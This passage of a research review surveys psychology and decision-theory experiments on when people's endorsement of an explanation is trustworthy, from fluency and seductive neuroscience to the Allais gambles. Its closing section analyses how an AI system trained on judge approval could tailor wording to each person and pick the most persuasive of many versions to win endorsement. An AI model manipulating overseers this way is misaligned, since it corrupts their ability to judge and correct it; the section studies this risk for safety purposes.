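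Explaining why a claim might be true has a similar effect. In experiments that Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross published in 1980, people read two case studies of firefighters. Some read cases suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the opposite. The experimenters then revealed that they had made the cases up, but many participants continued to believe in the relationship they had read about. The belief was more persistent among people whom the experimenters had asked to explain in writing why the relationship might hold.

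A likely reason is that the explanation no longer depended on the cases. Someone who has worked out that a bold firefighter will act quickly in an emergency can still think so after learning that the bold firefighter in the story didn't exist. That is a real but weak reason to believe the claim, so it may be reasonable to keep a little of the belief. But people in the other group could just as easily reason that a cautious firefighter makes fewer fatal mistakes. Each group kept the reasons for the side its story had supported, even though everyone now knew the story was false.

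An explainer who wants to persuade can therefore benefit from a false claim even if an opponent later exposes it, because the judge keeps the reasons they thought of while believing it. This danger may be smaller than the firefighter experiments suggest, since the people who wrote explanations had to find the reasons themselves. A judge who only listens to someone else's explanation may become less attached to it.

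## Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

Someone who only listens to an explanation runs a different risk, that of gaining little more than a feeling of understanding. Understanding is an ability. A person who understands why a bridge stands up can predict what would happen if a support were removed, work out how an unfamiliar kind of bridge carries its load, and notice a mistake in somebody else's explanation. Philosophers disagree about what else it involves, but according to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, even two opposed accounts identify understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions.

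The feeling of understanding is the sense that everything fits together. People can have an ability without this feeling. The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, describes experiments in which people heard words spoken by several voices over several days. Afterwards they recognised words faster and more accurately in those voices than in new ones, although they thought they had only been learning words. The opposite case, a strong feeling of understanding with little ability, matters more for endorsement after an explanation, because a judge who feels they understand a case will usually feel ready to give a verdict on it.

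### When ease is a good clue

People often take the ease of processing a claim, called fluency, as a sign that it is true. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which people were more inclined to believe statements they had seen before, statements in high contrast or a legible font, and rhyming aphorisms. These features seem to have little to do with truth, but relying on fluency is more reasonable than it appears.

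Suppose that half of all statements are true, and that someone has come across 40% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Out of 100 true and 100 false statements, 40 true ones and 10 false ones will feel familiar. A familiar statement then has a 40 in 50 chance of being true, or 80%, while an unfamiliar one has a 60 in 150 chance, or 40%. If the person's main source of news is a habitual liar, the proportions could be reversed, and a familiar statement would have only a 20% chance of being true. According to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen in *The seductions of clarity*, Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach concluded from a Bayesian analysis in 2010 that fluency is a good guide where people meet more true statements than false ones, and that it gets better as the ratio improves.

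People can also learn to interpret ease differently. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach that Vogel and colleagues describe, participants first judged statements in a setting where the high-contrast ones were false and the low-contrast ones were true. They then judged repeated statements as less likely to be true than new ones, the opposite of the usual result. In a later experiment that varied repetition and contrast together, participants learned to treat high contrast as a sign of falsehood but still treated repetition as a sign of truth.

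### Repetition, contrast and fonts

Vogel and colleagues tested whether every kind of ease affects every kind of judgment in the same way. In their first experiment, 264 people read 28 trivia statements, half of them false, and rated how interesting they were. They then saw 56 statements, half of them paraphrases of the earlier ones and half new. Some of these stood out from the background and others were faint. One group rated how true each statement was on a six-point scale, and another rated how pretty it looked. In the second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned only afterwards which of the two judgments to make.

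| Judgment | Repeated vs new content | High vs low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | 4.52 vs 4.09 | 4.36 vs 4.26 |
| Truth, second experiment | 4.61 vs 3.79 | 4.32 vs 4.08 |
| Beauty, first experiment | no measurable effect | 4.44 vs 3.44 |
| Beauty, second experiment | 3.54 vs 3.38 | 4.10 vs 2.82 |

Repetition mainly affected judgments of truth, while contrast had more effect on judgments of beauty. The faint print changed beauty ratings by a full point or more, so a weak manipulation doesn't explain its smaller effect on judgments of truth. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people rely most on the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question. They suspect that print affected belief more in earlier experiments because participants had no better clue.

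Since the repeated statements were paraphrases, an explainer could presumably make a claim more believable by rephrasing it several times, without adding any reason for it. Easy-to-read print would help much less. But these were trivia statements presented without reasons, and most people couldn't check them. People who hear reasons for a claim may rely less on how familiar it feels.

If ease makes people too trusting, difficulty might make them more careful, but a well-known experiment that seemed to show this did not hold up. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. With a normal font, 90% of the students got at least one wrong, compared with 35% with a hard-to-read font. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled the experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the font had no effect on how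 many problems people solved.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Things other than ease of reading can also create a feeling of understanding. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience is one of them. One of their 18 examples was the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. For some participants, the explanations also included a remark that brain scans had traced the curse to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

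All three groups (81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts) rated the good explanations as more satisfying than the bad ones. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying with neuroscience than without it.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, but there was no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. Ratings of good and bad explanations differed surprisingly little (0.89 against 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3), and even some experts gave high ratings to explanations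 that explained nothing.

The same team had also used the curse of knowledge as an example in a lecture course since 2008, with a different result. Each of 887 students rated one version on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the irrelevant neuroscience sentence lowered the good explanation's score from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's, from −0.04 to 0.07. However, this was a single example, and in the online study ratings varied about as much between examples as between good and bad explanations.

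The general effect is well established but not large. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own comprehension than when they gave jury verdicts or rated how convincing an explanation was. This is somewhat reassuring, because endorsement after an explanation depends on verdicts. Pictures of brains seem to add nothing. According to *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience text improved ratings, but adding a brain image did not improve them further.

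Neuroscience may not be the only science with this effect. Väth and colleagues report that Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, found a similar preference in several sciences for explanations that mention smaller parts or more basic processes, even irrelevant ones. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people find satisfying, including greater length, more causes, and a label that names the phenomenon without explaining it.

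### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured the gap between feeling and ability more directly in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
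3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

In several variations of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding of how mechanisms work more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the same illusion for devices in three studies with 607 people.

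One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker. They probably want to know how to connect their phone, not how short-range radio carries sound. Someone who can use the speaker may therefore truthfully say they know how it works, and notice the other meaning only when asked for the mechanism. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists also overestimate the depth and coherence of what they understand.

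Trying to explain one thing can lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things. The usual interpretation, that trying to explain a zipper reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of zippers, can't fully account for this. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device people had explained and for the other five. People may simply give lower ratings the second time they are asked, so two further experiments included a group who explained nothing. In these too, explaining one thing led people to report knowing less about others. For example, trying to explain zippers lowered their ratings for how snow forms.

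Failing to explain something therefore seems to make people more modest in general. That could be useful before a judge gives a verdict, but it means a fall in someone's rating doesn't measure how badly they understood that particular thing. The quality of their written explanation is better evidence of how well they understood it.

Most of this research concerns things people think they already understand, whereas a judge has just heard an explanation. Hearing one may well make the illusion of understanding worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people who watch an explanation are particularly prone to overestimate what they have learned, because they assume that if they can follow what happens on the screen, they understand the mechanism behind it.

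### Trout's case against the feeling

Trout argues that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good, and that much of it comes from two biases, one of which is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering their estimates as closer to what they believed had happened than they were. Explanations also usually come after the event, so the event seems more predictable than it was, and the explanation seems to account for it better than it does.

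Psychologists have found that a person is less likely to help someone in trouble when more bystanders are present. Trout suggests tricking a friend by saying that the research found the opposite. The friend will probably say the result was obvious and explain why. People can find a satisfying explanation for either result, so their satisfaction isn't evidence of which result is true.

The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1. Trout thinks people rely on the same confidence to judge when they can stop looking for an explanation. He cites Ptolemy, who thought it pointless to ask why things fall once it seemed clear that the Earth was at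 the centre of the universe. Trout concludes that only accuracy makes an explanation good, whether or not anyone feels they understand it.

These figures support a weaker conclusion than his claim that the feeling of understanding isn't even positively correlated with accuracy. The people who gave the most extreme odds were far too confident, but they were right more often than those who gave odds of 100 to 1, so their confidence was still somewhat informative. Satisfaction was also somewhat informative in the neuroscience experiments, since every group in Weisberg's study preferred the good explanations. People seem to treat the feeling of understanding as strong evidence of accuracy when it is only weak evidence.

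In 2004 the philosopher Henk de Regt objected that Trout had dismissed understanding itself, and defended a practical kind of understanding that helps people gain knowledge. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had fundamentally misinterpreted him. The dispute may not matter much for assessing a judge, because if understanding is partly a skill, as de Regt holds, testing that skill is more informative than asking whether the judge feels they understand.

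### Nguyen on clarity that ends inquiry

Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need some sign that they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they rely on how clear things feel, continuing while they feel confused and stopping once they feel they understand. If so, anyone who can create a false feeling of clarity can get people to stop before they notice what is wrong. Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that still needs testing.

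False clarity would have to imitate the experience of real understanding, in which scattered facts suddenly fit together and new explanations come easily. A conspiracy theory can produce both effects. Once someone accepts that a hidden group controls the news, they can explain any report that contradicts the theory as the group's work, and each new explanation makes the theory feel more powerful. Nguyen's other example is a university that reduces teaching to scores, which staff can add up, compare and use to justify decisions. This feels like insight into how well students are learning, even if the scores leave out most of what matters.

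A manipulator can also choose whatever story feels clearest, which is an advantage over an honest explainer, who has to describe the world as it is, including the untidy parts. Nguyen expects this to work best on subjects such as morality, where mistakes have no obvious consequences, unlike bridge-building, where a wrong theory makes bridges fall down. Christiano's proposal is most vulnerable here, because it selects explanations for being compelling and is meant for questions that judges can't check.

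Nguyen thinks Trout's advice to ignore the feeling of understanding suits scientists, who can wait for a theory to pass its tests, better than people who must decide today. Nguyen's remedy is to become suspicious of ideas that seem too clear, much as many people have learned to distrust snacks that are too delicious. But if the honest explainer also writes well, a suspicious judge will mark down the better explanation. It seems more sensible to treat great clarity as a reason to look for what has been left out than as a reason to disbelieve.

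### When clarity conveys more

Clear explanations often feel better because they are better. A patient who reads about an operation in plain English will usually learn more than one who reads the same facts in technical language, because the second patient won't understand much of the text. If the two give different verdicts, it may be because the first patient understood facts that the second missed.

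The reply doesn't justify the effect of repetition in Vogel's experiments, where half of the repeated statements were false and the second reading offered no new evidence. It is a stronger objection to the neuroscience research. Psychology writer Christian Jarrett argued that the supposedly superfluous neuroscience in a related study of popular articles came from real research and supported the findings the articles described. The sentence about the frontal lobe could similarly suggest to a reader that scientists had investigated the curse of knowledge in more than one way. But the sentence doesn't turn a restatement into an explanation, and the neuroscience experts, who were best placed to judge what it added, didn't rate explanations more highly for including it.

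When a judge prefers the clearer of two explanations, it may be the better one or just the easier one to accept. This makes explanations hard to rank. Ranking them by how clear they feel would reward ease of acceptance as well as quality, while ranking them by accuracy alone could favour one that the judge can't follow. The problem is especially pressing for explanations written by AI systems, because developers can adjust the style and length of these explanations at will.

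Testing what judges can do after hearing an explanation might separate the two kinds, but asking them whether they understood won't. They could explain it in their own words without looking at it, predict what would happen in a new case, or answer a question about a mechanism like those Rozenblit and Keil set. A clearer version that improves their answers has conveyed more, while one that raises only their ratings and their willingness to endorse probably hasn't.

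Experimenters could also give judges both sound and unsound explanations, each in an original and a clearer version. Here is how the results might look if half of the explanations were sound:

| Version | Sound ones endorsed | Unsound ones endorsed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Clearer, and better understood | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Clearer, but only easier to accept | 80% | 60% | 60% |

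Both of the clearer versions raise endorsement of sound explanations from 60% to 80%, so an experiment that used only sound explanations would show no difference between the two versions. The classroom figures from Väth and colleagues show the value of including bad explanations. Adding an irrelevant sentence of neuroscience made students worse at telling a good explanation from a bad one. They rated the good explanation 0.87 points above the bad one without the sentence, but only 0.21 points above it with the sentence.

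Passing a test of understanding doesn't show that an explanation is true. A student of Ptolemy's astronomy could restate it, apply it to a new planet and still believe the Sun goes round the Earth. A good test would therefore also check whether the judge can say what evidence would count against the explanation and can find an error the experimenters have planted in it. Planted errors are useful where nobody knows the right answer to the main question, though a judge who catches them might still miss the mistakes a skilled explainer would make or hide.

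## Whether hearing the principle explained settles the verdict

Someone can understand an explanation and still reject its conclusion. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky thought such rejections could be informative when the conclusion is a general rule for making decisions. Their idea was that the better people understand a sound rule, the more they follow it. Keith Stanovich and Richard West later called this the understanding/acceptance principle. If people stop breaking a rule once someone explains it, they were probably breaking it by mistake. If they understand the rule and still break it, the rule may be wrong or may not apply to the case.

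This would make endorsement after an explanation more reliable. Wording and order might sway people who had heard only a little, but a fuller explanation would bring them closer to the right answer however it was written. Researchers have tested the idea mainly on a pair of choices between gambles.

### The Allais choices

In May 1952 the American statistician Leonard Savage was in Paris to present his theory of rational choice. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of the rules of his own theory. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs what happened next, using the dollar amounts Savage later gave.

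| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain | Gamble 2: 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | Gamble 3: 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | Gamble 4: 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Gamble 1 guarantees a large fortune, and a chance at a huge one may not seem worth even a small risk of losing it. Winning is unlikely in both Gamble 3 and Gamble 4, so a 10% chance seems almost as good as 11%, and the prize in Gamble 4 is five times as big.

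In Savage's theory, a rational person gives each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and picks the gamble with the highest total. Let M be the value of winning $500,000, L the value of winning $2,500,000, and zero the value of winning nothing.

- Preferring Gamble 1 means that M > 0.10L + 0.89M, so 0.11M > 0.10L.
- Preferring Gamble 4 means that 0.10L > 0.11M.

No values of M and L satisfy both.

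### How Savage changed his mind

Savage's theory rests partly on what he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. By similar reasoning, people comparing two options should ignore any circumstances in which both would give them the same outcome.

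To apply this to Allais's gambles, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If one of tickets 12–100 comes up, the choice makes no difference in either pair. Without those tickets, Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4. Savage asked himself whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed his choice in the second pair from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He said he had corrected an error, though he still felt drawn to his original answers.

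The sure-thing principle did not determine which answer Savage should change. Someone could instead keep Gamble 4 and give up Gamble 1, which would satisfy the principle equally well. So even a judge who fully accepts the principle needs a further judgment to reach a verdict, and Savage made his while looking at the gambles in a new form.

Dietrich and colleagues argue that this new form was the main reason Savage changed his preference. He had known all the prizes and probabilities at lunch, so he had not misread anything. He had one preference when he saw the gambles as percentages and another when he saw them as tickets, and he trusted the second. Savage gave a similar example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any more, but then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the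 car. Savage called the temptation an error, but he did not explain why the man should compare $93.85 with nothing rather than with the price of the car.

The ticket table may even add content, because it shows which outcomes of the different gambles occur together, and Allais's description does not. Someone who picks Gamble 4 and draws ticket 1 knows that Gamble 3 would have paid $500,000. This is irrelevant in Savage's theory, but people who want to avoid regret may care about it. An explanation of the sure-thing principle can therefore change the presentation of the gambles, and perhaps their content, while also giving a reason to follow the principle.

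### Arguing people out of their choices

Savage had his own theory to defend, so he was not a typical judge. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tried similar arguments on 29 people. According to Dietrich and colleagues, 59% made the same choices as Savage had at lunch, then read an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S. The others, whose choices fitted the principle, read an argument for Allais's position by a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. But the gambles were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few for firm conclusions.

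Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people at the University of Osnabrück. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Herweg, Hippel and colleagues count the experiment as confirming the original result by modern standards. Participants chose between 30 pairs of gambles, including two pairs with the same structure as Allais's. They then saw those two pairs again, with their own answers and an argument for the position they had not taken, and chose again. A random draw picked one of the 32 choices to determine what each person won.

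At first, 60 people (41%) broke the sure-thing principle. After the arguments, 61 did. But this near-identical total conceals a lot of movement:

| Argument read | Who read it | Moved to the position it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's | 60 people who had broken the principle | 32 (53%) |
| Allais's | 87 people who had followed the principle | 31 (36%) |

Two more of the 87 switched to Gambles 2 and 3, the reverse of Allais's pattern. In all, 65 people (44%) either started or stopped following the principle, in nearly equal numbers.

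No group repeated the choices without reading an argument, and people often answer the same question differently the second time, so some might have switched anyway. Chance can't easily explain the effect of Allais's argument. Someone who follows the principle and then changes one answer at random is as likely to end up with the reverse pattern as with Allais's, but 31 people ended up with Allais's pattern and only two with the reverse. The effect of Savage's argument is less clear, because anyone who breaks the principle and then changes one answer for any reason ends up following it.

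Of the 32 people who moved towards Savage, 16 had started with the reverse of Allais's choices, a pattern for which Humphrey and Kruse knew of no argument. So only 16 people gave up Allais's choices to follow the principle, while 31 who had followed it switched to Allais's choices. By the end, 50 people made Allais's choices and 11 made the reverse ones, though the two patterns had been about equally common at the start. People seemed to treat a violation as a mistake when there was no argument for it, but to keep or even adopt one when they had heard a reason for it.

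The two groups read arguments with different content, so these changes are not reversals. The experiment shows that verdicts tend to follow the argument people hear, but it does not show that verdicts change when only the presentation changes. A judge who heard only Savage's argument could reasonably reach a different verdict from one who heard only Allais's.

Christiano's definition requires an explanation that covers both sides. Kruse tested the effect of reading both arguments in a 2022 doctoral thesis and found that people who read both were about as likely to switch as people who read only the opposing one. That makes it less likely that people in the main experiment were just doing what the experimenter seemed to want. It also suggests that adding the argument for someone's existing position does little to keep them from switching.

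### Endorsing the principle before seeing the gambles

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The participants had not yet seen any gambles. Diagrams explained each rule using coloured circles, each standing for an unspecified gamble. Participants could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves.

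One of the six main rules was independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. Under this rule, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C, as long as the chance of getting C is the same in both. 83% of participants selected this rule. They then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules, and 75% of those who had selected independence broke it at least once.

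Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict and let them change the rule, the gambles, both or neither. Of the 96 conflicts over independence, people resolved 34% by changing their gambles to fit the rule and 16% by dropping the rule, and left 47% unchanged. Across all six rules, they changed their gambles in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. The researchers conclude that violations can be mistakes by people's own standards, much as Savage thought his own violation was.

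They also offered the opposite of each rule, to check whether people would agree to anything. Only 14% selected the opposite of independence. When people resolved a conflict in the laboratory by making their gambles and rule agree, they sided with the sensible rules 79% of the time and with the opposites 36% of the time. But in a follow-up with 500 people online, which concentrated on independence, the opposite did just as well at this stage:

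| Rule that people had selected and then broken | Left the conflict | Changed gambles to fit the rule | Dropped the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (471 conflicts) | 40% | 31% | 24% |
| Its opposite (216 conflicts) | 41% | 31% | 22% |

People who had selected a senseless rule, the opposite of independence, were as willing to change their gambles to fit their rule as people who had selected independence. Only 25% selected the opposite rule, compared with 75% who selected independence, and online participants may have paid less attention. Still, changing a choice to fit a rule is weak evidence that someone has understood the reason for the rule.

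The online study also included puzzles that measure how well people resist tempting wrong answers. Under the understanding/acceptance principle, people who do well on these should be more willing to follow a sound rule. When their gambles conflicted with independence, people with below-average scores changed the gambles 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. People with above-average scores changed the gambles 27% of the time and dropped the rule 30% of the time. However, people who had understood the instructions better were more likely to select independence at the start.

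One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and changed them all to follow it. This person may have used the rule mainly to settle close decisions. If many people use rules this way, their revisions are weak evidence of what they would do when they strongly prefer one option.

### Abstract or case-by-case explanation

A possible reason for the conflicting results is that Nielsen and Rehbeck explained rules in the abstract, while the Osnabrück experiment explained what the principle required in a particular case. With coloured circles, independence seems obviously right and appears to cost nothing. Allais's gambles show people what they would have to give up. But the experiments also differed in several other ways:

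| | Osnabrück | Ohio State |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the principle | one pair of Allais-type choices | three possible violations of independence |
| What people heard | an argument from economists for the other position | a description of the rule, and later a notice that their choices conflicted with it |
| Alternatives shown | a rival position with reasons behind it | opposite rules and meaningless ones |
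| Who could revise | everyone | only people who had selected a rule and then broken it |
| What they could revise | the gambles | the gambles, the rule or both |

Herweg and colleagues suspected that several of these features had made the rules look better than they were. A sensible rule looks more attractive beside a senseless one. Calling it a "decision rule" and telling people their choices were inconsistent with it may also have implied that the rule was correct. Leaving out people who never selected the rule removes those most likely to have broken it on purpose.

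They changed these features in an experiment with 237 people in Bonn, mainly students. They still explained the rules in the abstract, but left out the senseless ones, called the others "choice assistants" and let everyone revise. Under one of the four rules, branch independence, replacing an outcome shared by two gambles with a different shared outcome should not change which gamble someone prefers. Allais's choices break this rule directly. Only 40% of the Bonn participants selected it, compared with 82% at Ohio State.

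A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and changing their gambles to fit it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations in these two groups were intentional, and for branch independence the share was 91%. Explaining a rule abstractly therefore doesn't guarantee that people will side with it.

When Herweg and colleagues left out people who had not selected a rule at the start, as the Ohio State analysis had, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 91% to 63% for branch independence. Showing the gambles in the Ohio State format to another 112 people made little difference for the rules that anyone still broke. The experiment did not test the other changes separately, so we can't tell from it how much each of them mattered.

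The Bonn classification may instead count too many violations as intentional. It treats a violation as a mistake only if the person corrects it, so someone who never selected a rule, broke it, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything counts as having broken it intentionally. Tired or bored participants would therefore raise the intentional share. They can't account for all of it, because in 29% of the intentional cases people had changed their minds about the rule.

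None of these experiments varied only the type of explanation. A cleaner test would show everyone the same gambles, give them the same chance to revise, and randomly assign them to read the abstract rule, an argument about those gambles, both or neither. In a related experiment by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, which Herweg and colleagues describe, people tended to revise their answers to fit independence when they saw two forms of the same choice side by side. This is further evidence that the form of an explanation matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of an abstract rule from that of an argument about a particular case.

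### Understanding a principle and still rejecting it

Stanovich and West tested the understanding/acceptance principle on a wider range of problems, partly by looking at who gives the textbook answer. If that answer is right, people who think more carefully or have more ability should give it more often. People with higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, did give it more often on many reasoning tasks.

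They reported an exception involving a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of people without it. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 others test positive anyway, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 1 in 51, or 2%, chance of having the disease. Yet people who put the chance above 90% had higher ability scores than people who put it below 10%.

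In 1999 Stanovich and West also gave people arguments for and against textbook answers to see which way their answers would shift. Answers did not shift strongly towards the textbook answer on the medical problem, where it is 2%, or on a problem about a witness who identifies a taxi as blue. The witness is right 80% of the time, but only 15% of the city's taxis are blue, so the textbook chance that the taxi was blue is 41%. Some philosophers dispute whether a city-wide figure should count in a particular case like this.

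The medical problem leaves much less room for dispute, because the person in it is chosen at random. The answer follows from counting, and it remains correct however many intelligent people reject it. If an explanation fails to convince them, they probably have not fully understood it. So people's refusal to accept a principle doesn't show that the principle is unsound unless there is separate evidence that they understood it.

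Stanovich and West thought the evidence from framing problems supported the rule that wording should not matter. They relied partly on the experiments by Sieck and Yates and by Takemura that LeBoeuf and Shafir later criticised, so the support is weaker than it looked. As with the sure-thing principle, people can't work out from the rule alone which of their answers to change.

The psychologist David Hardman raised a more basic objection in his 2001 reply to Stanovich and West, *The understanding/acceptance principle: I understand it, but don't accept it*. He sees little evidence that the principle can help anyone decide between rival theories of good reasoning. He adds that there is no evidence that rational norms succeed when people apply them to real decisions.

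Allais's gambles show how someone could be in the position Hardman describes. They could draw up Savage's ticket table, explain why the sure-thing principle makes the last column irrelevant, and correctly apply the principle to a new pair of gambles. They might still choose Gambles 1 and 4, because they value being certain of a fortune and only Gamble 1 offers that. A defender of the principle could reply that this person doesn't really understand it. But if understanding a principle requires accepting it, the claim that understanding leads to acceptance is true by definition and no experiment can test it.

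Experimenters would need to test understanding separately, then check whether people who score well are more likely to follow the principle. The online understanding score in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study partly does this, but it measured how well people understood the instructions about rules and revisions, not whether they understood why someone might accept or reject independence.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa avoids the problem through his definition of rationality. As Dietrich and colleagues explain it, behaviour is rational for a person if they don't want to change it after someone has analysed it for them. Some economists go further and hope to use people's corrections to recover their true preferences. Gilboa's definition allows two people to hear the same explanation, make opposite choices and both be rational. That may be acceptable for gambles, where people can want different things,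 but it is much less acceptable for the medical problem, where someone could misunderstand the explanation, stick to an answer of 90% and still count as rational.

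## Explanations written by AI systems

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers randomly assigned which wording participants read or which case they heard first. Presentation is much less random when an AI system has been trained to win approval. If its developers reward it whenever a judge endorses an action, training strengthens whatever made the endorsement more likely. That could be a better reason, but it could also be, without anyone intending it, a friendlier wording, a well-placed number or a smoother style.

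Average effects from ordinary experiments can understate how far an AI system could sway people by tailoring its wording to each person. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, 21% of students followed the wording of the disease problem in the usual direction and 7% went against it. Describing the outcomes to everyone as deaths would win the first group over to the risky program but lose the second. A system that could predict how each student would respond could win over both groups by choosing the wording for each student.

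### Choosing from ten versions

Suppose an AI system writes ten versions of an explanation with the same content, and each has a 30% chance of winning a particular judge's endorsement. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%. There is therefore about a 97% chance that at least one would succeed, and a system that can predict the judge's response will show that one. If the judge responds only to the content, all ten versions succeed or fail together, and the chance of endorsement stays at 30%.

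A developer who tested a single version would see a 30% success rate in both cases. Real judges may also be a mixture. For example, 25% might endorse the action under any version and 65% under none, while the other 10% have an independent 50% chance of endorsing it under each version. A single version would again get endorsements from 30% of judges, but choosing the best of ten for each judge would raise this only to 35%. The gain from selection depends on how many judges would change their verdict with the presentation, so developers need to measure how often verdicts change as well as endorsement rates.

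Selection can also make endorsement weaker evidence. Assume that whether an action is sound doesn't depend on what the judge thinks. Suppose half of the proposed actions are sound, and a judge who sees a single version of the explanation endorses 60% of the sound actions and 30% of the unsound ones.

| What the explainer shows | Sound actions endorsed | Unsound actions endorsed | Share of endorsed actions that are sound |
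|---|---|---|---|
| The only version | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| The best of ten independent versions | over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |
| The best of ten that stand or fall together | 60% | 30% | 67% |

If the versions are independent, the judge's endorsement barely raises the probability that the action was sound above the initial 50%. This is a worst case because it assumes that the explainer always knows which version will win the judge's endorsement. The versions might also differ in how much they help the judge understand, and selection could then favour better explanations as well as more seductive ones.

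The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski has made a related objection. He says that Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that she would adopt it once she learned what it was. Someone could build an accurate model of what people endorse and then search for whatever it scores highest. Demski doubts that people should endorse the result, because their endorsement is only a fallible guide to good reasoning and the top option probably scored highest because of a flaw in that guide.

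His objection applies to choosing actions and beliefs as well as presentations. He suggests that it would at least be safer to "quantilise", which means choosing at random from the high-scoring options instead of taking the best one. This protects well against a flaw that only a few options exploit, but it does little when flaws are common. In the example with ten independent versions, an explainer that picked at random from the two most promising would still succeed 91% of the time, because usually at least two of the ten would have worked.

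### Selection for persuasion and for approval

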